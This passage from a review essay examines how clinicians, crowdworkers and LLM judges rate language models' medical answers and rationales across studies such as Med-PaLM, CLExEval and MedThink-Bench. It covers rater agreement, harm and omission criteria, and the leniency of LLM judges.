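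The doctor's marks apply to the written reasoning, not to the process that produced the answer. Writing out the reasoning made almost no difference to InstructGPT's accuracy on these questions, so the model could often have reached its answers without doing so. The same caution applies to studies of newer models, such as *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, which compares DeepSeek R1's chain of thought with the reasoning of medical experts.

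### Correctness, relevance and completeness on Medbullets

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) used several raters per explanation in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, but less is known about the raters' expertise. The questions came from Medbullets, a website for medical students, and had five options each. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 received the correct answer and had to explain why it was right and why each of the other options was wrong.

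Raters judged both models' explanations for 30 questions, with three ratings per explanation. They measured completeness by ticking every answer option that the explanation convincingly showed to be right or wrong, with one point per tick. They scored correctness (whether the information was true) and relevance (whether it related to the question) from 1 to 5.

| Average score, out of 5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 |
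|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.35 | 2.67 |
| Correctness | 4.45 | 4.35 |
| Relevance | 4.61 | 4.53 |

The models differ most clearly in completeness. Hother's marks leave this out, because a text can contain only correct steps and still ignore three of the options. For a doctor, the reasons against the alternatives can matter as much as the reasons for the diagnosis.

Raters may have understood the completeness question differently. One item involved ranking four heart tissues from fastest to slowest at conducting electrical signals. GPT-4 gave the correct order and used it to reject each of the other options, yet one rater gave it a single point, for the correct option. This rater may have thought the task was to tick the answer the explanation supported. Chen and colleagues did not calculate agreement on completeness, which they considered subjective.

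Raters' agreement on correctness was 0.60 on Bennett's S, which assumes that all five scores are equally likely by chance. If S was calculated from exact matches, raters gave the same score about 68% of the time. But the averages suggest that most scores were 4 or 5. If all of them were, two raters would match about half the time by chance, and the same 68% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.35.

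### Whether the raters could judge correctness

Chen and colleagues recruited the raters through Prolific, which also supplied the workers for the STaR rankings. The raters lived in the United States, held a master's degree or doctorate in medicine or healthcare, and earned $12 an hour. They could have been practising physicians, nurses, public health researchers or hospital managers. The paper reports no check of medical licences or test of the raters' knowledge. Chen and colleagues excluded ratings from people who worked much faster than average, which removes careless raters but doesn't show that the rest were qualified.

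At least one rater pointed out a technical mistake in a PaLM 2 explanation but still scored the explanation 4 out of 5, "mostly correct". The question was about a young woman with asthma, and the gold answer was that her lungs would transfer gas into the blood normally. The explanation included this correct answer, but also the false claim that asthma raises the share of a full breath that a person can blow out in the first second. Asthma lowers it.

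That score seems generous. One of the wrong options was that this share would be higher, so PaLM 2's false claim would make that option correct too. The explanation also contradicted itself about whether asthma lowers or raises two other measures of breathing. The rater didn't mention this contradiction in the comment. A rater who considered only the support for the gold answer could have ignored both problems.

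In another explanation, PaLM 2 described a blood pH of 7.52 as normal, although it is too high. It also reported normal blood sugar and low urine chloride, but the question gave no result for either test. Measuring urine chloride was the correct next step. Hother could have marked these errors as failures of reading comprehension. Chen and colleagues' scheme has no separate category for such errors, so they would have to lower the correctness score.

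The average correctness scores differ by only 0.10, although GPT-4 answered 61% of Medbullets questions correctly by itself and PaLM 2 only 43%. Explaining a given answer may be easier than finding it, which would narrow the gap, or the raters may have missed some of PaLM 2's mistakes. The researchers could have checked for missed mistakes by planting known errors in a few explanations and counting how many the raters found. They could also have shown raters the explanations that medical professionals had written for the same questions.

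The automatic scores were inconclusive. For GPT-4's 30 explanations, three scores from an LLM judge had correlations of 0.22 to 0.32 with human correctness ratings, below the roughly 0.36 needed for statistical significance. Their correlations with completeness ratings were negative, which might reflect poor judging by the LLM, confusion among the raters, or both.

### Eleven doctors check answers in three languages

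In *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri (2025) had 11 doctors check a newer model's reasoning. To train that model, they had a larger model write more than 500,000 rationales for exam questions in English, Italian and Spanish. They gave the larger model relevant Wikipedia passages and the gold answer, as in STaR's rationalization step. They then discarded the rationales that ended in a different answer, fewer than 5% of the total.

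They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 34,293 of the rationales. It now got right 45% of the questions it had previously answered wrongly, with almost no difference between languages. To find out why it still failed on others, two doctors read 20 of its wrong answers and identified the main kinds of error. The researchers turned these into three questions:

- Does the answer take into account the useful elements of the question?
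- Does it contain mistakes in medical knowledge?
- Does it contain logical mistakes?

These closely match the three skills that Hother marked, although the doctors derived them three years later from a different model's errors. The 11 doctors then applied them to another 75 answers, about seven each, in their native languages. Ferrazzi and colleagues name lack of medical knowledge as the main problem but give no error rates, so nobody can compare the result with Hother's figures. The answers they print were all marked wrong. If the whole sample consisted of wrong answers, it could not reveal reasoning mistakes behind right ones.

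The model misdiagnosed a man who had a rash, inflamed joints, red eyes and sores on the penis after a risky sexual contact, because it got a medical fact wrong. It ruled out Reiter's syndrome, a form of arthritis that follows an infection, on the grounds that the syndrome does not typically cause such a rash or sores, and chose syphilis instead. The doctor pointed out that both are classic signs of Reiter's syndrome, which was the correct diagnosis. Someone without medical training would have had no reason to object, because the model eliminated the alternatives in an orderly way.

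Only one doctor read each answer, and in another case a second doctor might well have agreed with the model. A woman with rheumatoid arthritis still had pain and swelling in both wrists after six months on methotrexate, a standard drug for the disease. The model recommended adding a stronger drug. The doctor marked this as an error because the patient had partly improved and needed more time, but European guidelines advise changing the treatment if it has not reached its target after six months.

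The categories also do not record how dangerous a mistake is. One of the Italian answers concerned a man who had fallen two metres onto his feet and had tingling in his thigh and abnormal sensations in both feet. The model chose to sit him up to examine his neck. The doctor recorded a logical error because the model's reasoning left out the risk that sitting up could make a spinal injury worse. A harmless logical error would have received the same mark. The clinicians who rated answers by Google's Med-PaLM, by contrast, judged possible harm separately.

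## Clinicians rate medical answers for consensus, harm and omission

In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) had clinicians rate answers by Med-PaLM, a medical version of Google's PaLM, for mistakes, possible harm and missing content. Med-PaLM is long out of date, but researchers were still adapting the rating questions in 2026.

These answers are broader than rationales. Most of the questions were common web searches such as "How serious is atrial fibrillation?", with no answer options and no gold answer. The model replied with a paragraph that mixed information, explanation and advice, so raters could not separate the answer from the reasons and judge whether the reasons justified it.

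The criteria still apply to rationales, because much of each answer consists of reasons. When asked what night sweats indicate, Med-PaLM listed conditions that can cause them, from menopause to cancer, and advised anyone with persistent night sweats to see a doctor. A patient may also act on a rationale for a diagnosis, and could be harmed if it is wrong, leaves out a warning or doesn't apply to them.

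### Fourteen rating questions

Clinicians rated each answer on 12 questions. Six concern comprehension, recall and reasoning, and match the six marks Hother gave to exam answers. Singhal and colleagues held focus groups and interviews with clinicians in the UK, the US and India to find out what else mattered, then added questions about scientific consensus, harm, completeness and bias.

Three clinicians tested the questions by rating the same 25 answers from each of three datasets. After more interviews, the researchers revised the questions' wording and response options. They also wrote instructions with example ratings, and revised them until the three clinicians approached the task in much the same way. Laypeople answered two further questions.

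| Rater | Criterion | What the rater judged |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Scientific consensus | Whether the answer is in line with scientific and clinical consensus or opposed to it, or whether no clear consensus exists |
| Clinician | Extent of harm | How serious the harm could be, from none to death |
| Clinician | Likelihood of harm | How likely harm is |
| Clinician | Correct comprehension | Any sign that the question was clear to the writer |
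| Clinician | Correct recall | Any relevant or correct fact |
| Clinician | Correct reasoning | Any correct step in the reasoning |
| Clinician | Incorrect comprehension | Any sign of a misunderstood question |
| Clinician | Incorrect recall | Any irrelevant or incorrect fact |
| Clinician | Incorrect reasoning | Any incorrect step in the reasoning |
| Clinician | Inappropriate or incorrect content | Whether the answer has any content it shouldn't |
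| Clinician | Missing content | Whether the answer omits anything it shouldn't, and if so, whether the omission is of great or little clinical importance |
| Clinician | Bias | Whether any information is inaccurate or inapplicable for a particular group of patients |
| Layperson | Relevance | How well the answer addresses the intent of the question |
| Layperson | Helpfulness | Whether the answer helps the user, for example to reach a conclusion or decide what to do next |

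The definitions of correct and incorrect recall overlap. A true but irrelevant fact counts as correct recall because it is true, and as incorrect recall because it is irrelevant. A high rate of incorrect recall could therefore mean that a model makes false claims or irrelevant ones.

### Results for two models and clinicians

In the study, a panel of clinicians and two 540-billion-parameter models answered 140 questions. One model, Flan-PaLM, was a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions. The other, Med-PaLM, was Flan-PaLM with a small amount of extra training on 65 example answers from clinicians. A second panel of nine clinicians rated the answers without knowing their source. Only one clinician and one of five laypeople in India rated each answer.

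| Share of answers | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| In line with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Potentially harmful | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Inappropriate or incorrect content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Important content missing | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Biased information | 7.9% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Addresses the question's intent (lay rating) | 90.8% | 94.4% | 95.9% |
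| Helpful (lay rating) | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

Flan-PaLM answered 67.6% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam correctly, a record at the time, but almost half of its answers to patients left out something important. The exam questions are multiple choice, so a model can pick the right option even if it can't write an answer that includes what a patient needs to be told.

Med-PaLM's answers scored about as well as the clinicians' on consensus and harm. But they contained inappropriate or incorrect content 13 times as often, and laypeople found them helpful less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the extra training made Med-PaLM's answers more detailed, which reduces omissions but makes mistakes more likely.

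The similar harm rates don't show that the answers were equally safe, because the sample was small. The clinicians' 5.7% is eight answers out of 140, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 11%. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), an earlier version of the same paper, reports that raters thought 11.0% of Flan-PaLM's answers could lead to severe injury or death, compared with 1.7% of Med-PaLM's and 1.1% of the clinicians'. The last two figures amount to about two answers each, so the study could easily have missed a real difference in how often the answers were dangerous.

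Only one clinician rated each answer, so readers cannot calculate agreement between raters or tell whether an answer rated as harmful was dangerous or its rater was unusually strict.

### True answers that can do harm

Clinicians judged 29.7% of Flan-PaLM's answers potentially harmful but found inappropriate or incorrect content in only 16.1%. So at least 13.6%, or about 19 answers, were judged potentially harmful even though the rater found no such content in them. Raters may have recorded some of the faults under recall or reasoning instead. But omissions probably explain many of these cases, since they were three times as common as incorrect content.

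With Med-PaLM the difference went the other way. At least 12.8% of its answers had inappropriate or incorrect content that the rater considered harmless.

One question was about what happens when listeria, a food-borne infection, goes untreated. A physician answered that most people with mild symptoms need no treatment because the body fights off the infection, but that severe cases can lead to life-threatening complications such as meningitis. Both statements are true for most people, but the 2022 version lists this among the physicians' incomplete answers.

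A pregnant woman with a mild fever could conclude from this answer that she doesn't need treatment. Listeria can cause miscarriage or stillbirth even when the mother's symptoms are mild, and prompt antibiotics can protect the baby. A rater who only checked each statement against a textbook might find no errors.

Med-PaLM's answer to the same question doesn't mention pregnancy either. But it tells readers with listeria that their doctor will probably prescribe antibiotics, so a pregnant reader would be more likely to seek treatment. The two answers share an omission but probably differ in their potential for harm, which is a good reason to rate harm and missing content separately.

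In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had physicians rate whether an answer tells the reader about risks and contraindications (reasons not to use a treatment). They chose this criterion instead of possible harm because it complements correctness. A patient can be harmed by a missing warning as well as by false information. Six physicians rated 300 answers to real patients' questions, with three physicians per answer.

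When the physicians rated whole answers, their agreement, measured by Randolph's kappa, was 0.74 for correctness and 0.71 for relevance but only 0.24 for risks. Randolph's kappa corrects for chance in the same way as Bennett's S. Rating individual sentences raised agreement on correctness to about 0.9, but agreement on risks stayed below 0.45. Bologna and colleagues suggest that sentence ratings work poorly for criteria that depend on noticing missing information. To notice a missing warning, a physician must first think of it, and different physicians may think of different warnings. Ratings of omission may therefore be among the least reliable, even though omissions can be dangerous.

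### Problems with rating consensus, harm and bias

Of the three options for scientific consensus, "opposed to consensus" marks a fault in the answer, while "no consensus" describes the state of medical knowledge. A careful answer to an unsettled question can't be rated as in line with consensus, so a score below 100% doesn't always mean that the answers were bad.

*HealMed* (2026), a test of medical models in several languages, instead scores consensus on five levels, from clearly opposed to fully aligned. The middle level is for answers that are not clearly wrong but leave the evidence or the uncertainty unclear. An answer that explained an open debate well could presumably score higher. Evaluators score the match with the reference answer separately, so a sound answer doesn't lose consensus marks just for differing from it.

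Consensus also changes over time, and a model trained on older texts may repeat advice that doctors have since abandoned. Singhal and colleagues add that consensus often exists only on topics that matter to large or powerful groups. For patients with a rare condition, there may be no agreed view to compare an answer with.

Harm ratings involve more guesswork. Clinicians had to assume that a patient or doctor might act on the answer, then estimate how serious the result could be. They considered only harm to physical and mental health. The severity scale came from a US government agency, which uses it to classify harm to patients during care. Doctors often disagree about severity even in those cases, where they know what happened to the patient. Singhal and colleagues therefore describe their harm ratings as subjective estimates.

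The question about bias had a different weakness, because most of the 140 medical questions did not mention a particular group of patients and so gave the models little opportunity to treat groups differently. Med-PaLM's rate of 0.8% corresponds to about one answer. Under the bias question's wording, a rater could in principle flag the physician's answer about listeria, because its reassurance doesn't apply to pregnant women, but the rater would have to think of a group that neither the medical question nor the answer mentions.

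### Ratings in English and Kinyarwanda

Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) adapted the criteria for Rwanda in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*. Community health workers in four districts recorded questions about typical patients in Kinyarwanda. Local general practitioners and nurses answered them, as did five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini-2. Six senior doctors then rated answers to 506 of the questions, 401 in English and 105 in Kinyarwanda.

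The doctors scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including clear communication and whether the answer took account of local culture and resources. The researchers merged the paired questions about correct and incorrect comprehension, recall and reasoning into one score per skill. This makes rating faster, but unlike Hother's separate marks, a single score can't record both a success and a failure for the same skill.

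In English, Gemini-2 averaged 4.56 and GPT-4o 4.53. Gemini-2 outscored the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points, and the weakest of the five models still scored significantly higher than the clinicians. The general practitioners did better at avoiding irrelevant content (4.02) than at including everything important (3.38), and the nurses' scores were similar. Rutunda and colleagues think the raters preferred the models' structured and comprehensive answers to the clinicians' shorter ones.

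Meditron-70B produced unusable text in Kinyarwanda. The other four models scored an average of 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English but still did better than the clinicians. Some of the drop could be due to the questions, since the raters saw different ones in each language. An average across 11 criteria could also hide a larger drop on one of them, such as omission.

In the study by Rutunda and colleagues, two doctors rated each answer separately and then discussed any scores that differed by more than one point. The researchers removed the 18 questions on which the doctors could not resolve such differences. This makes the final scores more consistent, but the cases on which experienced doctors still disagree may be the hardest, and a health worker would still have to deal with them.

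### Longer answers and missing content in Kenya

A Kenyan study found larger differences between models and clinicians. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) used 507 short patient descriptions written by Kenyan nurses. Five models and a group of recently qualified Kenyan doctors responded to them. Six family physicians, who were not told the source of each response, rated the responses on 11 criteria similar to those in the Rwandan study. Higher scores are better on every criterion, so a high score for omission means little was missing.

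| Criterion | Clinicians | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Accuracy and expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| Logical structure | 2.96 | 4.30–4.73 |
| Understanding of the question | 2.99 | 4.32–4.74 |
| Omission of critical information | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Extent of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Clarity and professionalism | 3.95 | 4.65–4.80 |
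| Local culture and resources | 4.33 | up to 4.86 |
| Unnecessary information | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |
| Demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91–4.94 |

The clinicians scored lowest for omission, but their task differed from the models'. They replied as if advising a nurse, so they could reasonably leave out what a nurse already knows, and they wrote by hand. The models' prompt described them as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and told them to use local guidelines. The clinicians' median response was 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 words for DeepSeek-R1 to 1,015 for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

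An answer several times as long will usually leave out less, and the raters hardly penalised the extra length, giving clinicians and models almost the same scores for unnecessary information. Either nearly everything in the long responses was relevant, or the raters tolerated detail that a busy nurse might not. Giving everyone the same word limit would test how much of the gap is due to length.

Length could also have revealed which responses came from models, and Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have guessed. They also point out that a low score may reflect a sensible choice. A clinician who knows that a drug is unavailable or too expensive may not recommend it, even if the guidelines do. Such a response should score well on the criterion for local resources, but it can lose marks on the criteria for omission or agreement with guidelines.

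Just over half of the clinicians had less than a year's experience. Mwaniki and colleagues chose them because such doctors often supervise nurses in Kenyan public clinics. The comparison is therefore realistic for those clinics but is weak evidence about experienced doctors. As with the crowdworkers' explanations in CoS-E, the result depends heavily on who wrote the human texts and under what conditions.

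Raters often disagreed. Weighted kappa, which treats near misses as smaller disagreements, ranged from 0.07 to 0.55 across the criteria for clinicians' responses and from −0.10 to 0.40 for the models'. Low values are unsurprising for the models because most of their scores were high, but the clinicians' scores were well below the top on most criteria. Random disagreement is unlikely to produce gaps as large as 1.5 or 2 points between the models' and clinicians' scores, but a shared preference for long, orderly text could explain part of them.

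### Which criteria studies use and how many report agreement

Few studies use as many criteria as these. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviews 71 studies in which people rated models' health answers, and groups the criteria under six headings.

| Criterion | Studies that used it (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56 |
| Relevance | 38 |
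| Completeness | 37 |
| Clarity | 27 |
| Safety | 18 |
| Consistency | 13 |

Only 12 studies rated whether an answer could cause harm. They included ten of the 45 on public health, which covers information for patients and the public, but two of the 26 on clinical uses such as diagnosis and treatment. One study in the review rated whether answers gave suitable warnings. Researchers may assume that a doctor will catch a dangerous suggestion, or that an accurate answer is a safe one. The listeria example gives reason to doubt the second assumption.

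The same word can also mean different things in different studies. Yang and colleagues classified "usefulness" as relevance, completeness or clarity, depending on how each study defined it. Five studies did not define their criteria.

An earlier review, *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* by Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), covered 142 studies and sorted their criteria into 17 kinds, including empathy, bias and trust. Studies of clinical decision support tools had a median of two raters and 22 rated texts, compared with four raters and 48 texts for studies of patient education. Tam and colleagues suggest that qualified raters for clinical decisions are harder to find and more expensive.

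Each expert rating in the Rwanda study cost $9.17. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that, even at a tenth of that price, checking one question per working day from each of the country's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost over $13 million a year.

Many studies leave out details that readers need to judge the ratings. In the 2024 review, 41 of the 142 studies reported that raters did not know the source of the texts, 20 reported that they did, and most of the rest gave no information. Only five measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, and three with the intraclass correlation coefficient. Bologna and colleagues found that four of 14 studies with expert raters reported how well the raters agreed, and the original Med-PaLM study was not one of the four.

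For clinical uses, Tam and colleagues recommend at least 130 texts and six raters. The Med-PaLM study had more of both, but it could not measure agreement because only one clinician rated each answer. Tam and colleagues also recommend that raters discuss their differences, revise the guidelines and rate again until they reach an agreed standard, such as a kappa of 0.7. Raters who have discussed the same texts several times may share a mistake, so a final round on new texts, without discussion, would test the guidelines better.

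## Physicians score the reasoning behind a diagnosis

Unlike most of the questions that Med-PaLM answered, a diagnostic case usually has a single right answer, so researchers can compare the score for the reasoning with whether the diagnosis was correct. *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 40 rare cases and also tested the effect of giving the models less information about the patient.

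Clinicians took the cases from a public collection of case reports and prepared five versions of each, with progressively less information. GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small model trained for medicine, diagnosed every version and wrote out their reasoning. Two raters then scored each of the 400 answers on seven dimensions, for a total of 5,600 scores. Two of the four raters were licensed and the other two were senior interns with four and a half years of medical education, although the paper's abstract attributes the scores to expert physicians.

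Both models are outdated. The researchers also tried GPT-5.1 but excluded it because it refused to write its reasoning step by step.

### Seven dimensions on a five-point scale

Raters gave each dimension a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The paper prints average scores for five of the seven.

| Dimension | What the rater judges | GPT-4o-mini | HuatuoGPT-o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic precision | Whether the final diagnosis is correct and specific | 0.713 | 0.654 |
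| Differential reasoning | The range and depth of the alternative diagnoses | 0.876 | 0.552 |
| Evidence integration | Use of the facts of the case, with nothing invented | 0.888 | 0.725 |
| Justification depth | How fully the text explains the link from evidence to diagnosis | 0.874 | 0.719 |
| Completeness vs overload | Coverage of key findings without irrelevant detail | – | – |
| Clinical plausibility | Whether the medicine is sound | – | – |
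| Communication | Clarity, structure and professional presentation | 0.938 | 0.777 |
| Overall | | 0.867 | 0.699 |

For diagnostic precision, 0 means a wrong diagnosis and 1 means a correct, precise and well-justified one. For differential reasoning, 0 means a single diagnosis with no justification and 1 means a systematic comparison of three to five alternatives.

"Completeness vs overload" combines two opposite faults that Wiegreffe and colleagues kept separate, so a score of 0.5 could mean that an answer left out key findings or obscured them with too much detail.

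GPT-4o-mini led by 0.17 overall but by only 0.06 on diagnostic precision. If the overall score is a simple average of the seven criteria, an answer with the wrong diagnosis could still score 6/7, or 0.86, which is about GPT-4o-mini's average.

The models differed most in differential reasoning, and the prompts may explain part of that gap. Both models had instructions to list three to five possible diagnoses, as the rubric requires for full marks. But GPT-4o-mini's prompt also included a worked example and an instruction to act as a senior diagnostician, while HuatuoGPT-o1's included neither.

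Agreement between raters was high, with an intraclass correlation of 0.802. This statistic compares the variation between answers with the variation between raters, and 1 means perfect agreement. It tends to be higher when the answers differ widely in quality, as they probably did here, since some were about complete cases and others about cases with few clues left. Because it is a single figure for the whole study, it also doesn't show whether the raters agreed more about the diagnosis than about, for example, the depth of the justification.

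### Accuracy with fewer clues

GPT-4o-mini diagnosed 95.0% of the cases correctly from the full narrative and 32.5% from the sparsest version. The first and last rows of the table below come from the paper. The middle rows are reconstructed from its figures on wrong diagnoses at each level.

| Version of the case | GPT-4o-mini | HuatuoGPT-o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full narrative | 95.0% | 77.5% |
| Name of the diagnosis removed | 65.0% | 60.0% |
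| Strongest clue removed | 62.5% | 47.5% |
| Two strongest clues removed | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Most major clues removed or made general | 32.5% | 22.5% |

The full narrative still contained the name of the disease, so a model could find the right answer in the text. On the reconstructed figures, removing the name alone lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 30 points, almost half of the total fall. When it actually had to diagnose the case, its accuracy was at best about 65%.

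Ajmal M. and colleagues call the fall a "verbosity bias", a term other researchers usually use for a rater's preference for long texts. Here it means that the model's accuracy depends on detailed, explicit wording in the case. The authors take this as a sign that the model matches descriptions to diseases more than it reasons about causes.

The fall is weak evidence for that interpretation, because doctors also make more mistakes when they have less information. Nobody asked doctors to diagnose the same reduced cases, so there is no human figure for comparison. In the sparsest versions, several diseases may fit the remaining information, and the best answer might be that the diagnosis is uncertain.

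HuatuoGPT-o1 diagnosed 77.5% of the cases correctly from the full narrative and 92.5% correctly in at least one version. The authors conclude that it had knowledge it could not reliably use in a long text. But the 92.5% figure counts a case as correct if any of five attempts succeeds, which would raise the score of any model whose answers vary with the wording.

GPT-4o-mini's writing deteriorated much less than its diagnoses. In the sparsest versions, it averaged 0.881 for communication and 0.453 for diagnostic precision. Its justification score never fell below 0.5, even when the diagnosis was wrong. HuatuoGPT-o1's often fell to 0.25, so a reader would have had more warning of its mistakes.

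One case concerned a newborn who had vomited since birth because of pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach. Both models received the case with only the name of the disease removed, and both diagnosed duodenal atresia, a blockage slightly further along. GPT-4o-mini rejected four alternatives in an orderly list that did not include pyloric atresia. HuatuoGPT-o1 mentioned pyloric atresia, but then described an operation that supposedly confirmed duodenal atresia. Human raters gave HuatuoGPT-o1's diagnosis a score of 0, while LLM judges gave it full marks, even though the researchers had given them the correct diagnosis.

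### LLM judges and physicians

Ajmal M. and colleagues estimate that their study took about 1,000 hours of the panel's time. An LLM judge is much faster, but few researchers check one thoroughly. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies, of which 36 did not test the judge for bias and 13 involved no human experts. None of the 49 tested how well the judge graded the severity of errors.

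In *CLExEval*, four models judged 142 items that the human raters had scored 0.25 or lower. The judges saw the full case, the rubric and the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini still gave a passing score of at least 0.75 to 47.9% of these failures, and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 passed 56.7%. Llama-3.1-8B passed 88.7%, and HuatuoGPT-o1 passed every item for which it returned a valid score. Because the set contained only failures, the test doesn't measure how often a judge would reject good reasoning.

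GPT-4o-mini passed 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses, where it had the correct diagnosis for comparison, but 97.0% of the failures in differential reasoning, where it had no model answer.

HuatuoGPT-o1 also gave its own answers a higher score (0.882) than the other judges did (0.786). The authors consider this self-preference, but a judge that passes almost everything will also give its own answers high scores.

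In a specialist field, doctors may notice differences that a judge misses altogether. Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology*, used 200 infertility cases from a hospital in Chengdu, China. DeepSeek-R1 saw each patient's details and the treatment plan that doctors had chosen, and wrote reasoning that led from one to the other. It did this with three different prompts:

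- no worked examples
- five examples picked at random, with brief reasoning by experts
- six examples that physicians had selected to cover the main kinds of treatment, with detailed reasoning

Two board-certified reproductive physicians, each with over ten years' experience, scored all 600 texts from 1 to 5 on three criteria. They did not know which prompt had produced each text. GPT-4o scored the same texts on the same criteria. Each cell below gives the physicians' average first and GPT-4o's second.

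| Prompt | Logic and clarity | Use of key information | Clinical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 4.18 / 4.00 | 4.30 / 3.98 | 3.85 / 3.96 |
| Random examples | 4.31 / 4.00 | 4.42 / 4.00 | 3.91 / 3.98 |
| Selected examples | 4.56 / 4.00 | 4.66 / 4.00 | 4.18 / 3.98 |

The physicians scored the reasoning written with selected examples significantly higher on all three criteria. GPT-4o hardly distinguished between the texts, giving almost every one a 4. Its averages for clinical accuracy are close to the physicians', so a researcher who compared only the averages might mistake it for a good judge.

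Both partners in one couple carried a harmful gene variant, and their embryos needed genetic testing. According to the physicians, this required injecting a single sperm into each egg, because stray genetic material could otherwise contaminate the test. When the prompt contained no examples or random ones, DeepSeek-R1 produced the rationale that ordinary IVF was sufficient because the man's semen was normal. This argument would be sensible for many other couples, and a judge without specialist knowledge could easily accept it.

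The physicians' agreement with each other is harder to assess. Liu and colleagues emphasize that the two physicians' scores were within one point of each other on 88% to 100% of texts. But if nearly all scores are 4 or 5, two people will almost always score within a point, and the average scores for different prompts differed by less than half a point. Both physicians also worked at the same hospital. The selected examples differed from the random ones in number, detail and variety, so the study can't show which of these improved the reasoning.

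### Checking for steps that experts wrote

An LLM judge agreed much better with experts in Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They created MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult medical questions. Two physicians independently wrote out the reasoning steps for each question, and a third settled any disagreement. The judge then decided whether the model's rationale supported each step:

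score = expert steps that the rationale supports / all expert steps

Medical professionals and GPT-4o-mini both scored the rationales of 12 models. When GPT-4o-mini had the expert reasoning steps, its scores for individual models correlated with the professionals' at 0.68 to 0.87. Without those steps, it had to estimate how many steps a question needed and how many of them the rationale contained, and the correlations fell to between 0.01 and 0.27. Its average scores for the 12 models then ranged from 0.82 to 0.91, while the professionals' averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.76.

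GPT-4o-mini was also the judge that passed nearly half of the failures in *CLExEval*, so the expert steps probably matter more than the choice of model. These steps replace a general judgement of quality with yes-or-no questions about particular statements. Without them, a judge needs enough medical knowledge to notice what is missing, and in *CLExEval* the judges had the right diagnosis but not the reasons that should lead to it. The smallest judges did poorly even with the steps. Models with 1 to 8 billion parameters gave average scores of 0.70 to 0.89, while larger models gave the same rationales 0.52 to 0.55.

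The medical professionals and GPT-4o-mini both checked for the same annotated steps, so the high correlations show only that GPT-4o-mini can find listed steps in a text about as well as a doctor can. The share of steps found may still be a poor measure of reasoning. A rationale could contain every step and also a dangerous false claim without losing marks, and one that reached the answer through different but sound reasoning would score badly.

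In one question, a man developed pneumonia after a week in hospital following a stroke. The expert reasoning had three steps: the test results suggest a bacterial infection, the patient probably caught it in hospital, and *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause of early pneumonia in such patients. Llama-3.3-70B covered the first two steps but chose a different bacterium. It scored 2/3 because all steps count equally, even though the step it missed decides the answer.

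The third step is also questionable. Doctors usually call hospital pneumonia "early" only in about the first four days of a stay, and this patient had been in the hospital for a week. An LLM judge will repeat any mistake in the steps it receives.

The judge took about five hours to do work that took people about 62 hours. These times don't include writing the steps, which experts must do for every new question. Writing them is practical for a fixed test, but nobody can do it in advance for every patient a doctor might see.

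### What a reasoning score adds to a correct diagnosis

In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 300 cases from a public hospital in Johannesburg and found a correlation of 0.85 between scores for the diagnosis and scores for the clinical reasoning. They argue that this rules out diagnosis by superficial pattern-matching. The correlation also seems to support the view that reasoning scores simply follow the correctness of the diagnosis, in which case there would be little point in paying physicians to produce them.

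A jury of three language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1) gave both scores. It compared the ten models' answers with a reference diagnosis and reasoning that a panel of two specialists had written for each case. Bassett and colleagues define the reasoning score as how closely the model's causal story and key evidence match the panel's. A model that has diagnosed the wrong disease can hardly match the panel's argument for the right one, so a high correlation between the two scores partly follows from the definition.

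They also write that the jury had no access to the panel's reasoning, although the definition requires a comparison with it. If the jury saw only the panel's diagnosis, it had little else to base a reasoning score on. It did not see the patient's record either, so it could not have noticed an invented symptom or test result.

The jury's reasoning scores resembled human ones, correlating at 0.66 with the scores that specialist panels gave to 300 answers. A second human panel, which like the jury worked without the patient's record, gave scores that correlated at only 0.31 with those of the first. But that comparison used just 30 answers, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.6. The jury was also about one point stricter than the specialist panels. The answers that the specialists scored themselves would better test whether better reasoning goes with better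 diagnosis.

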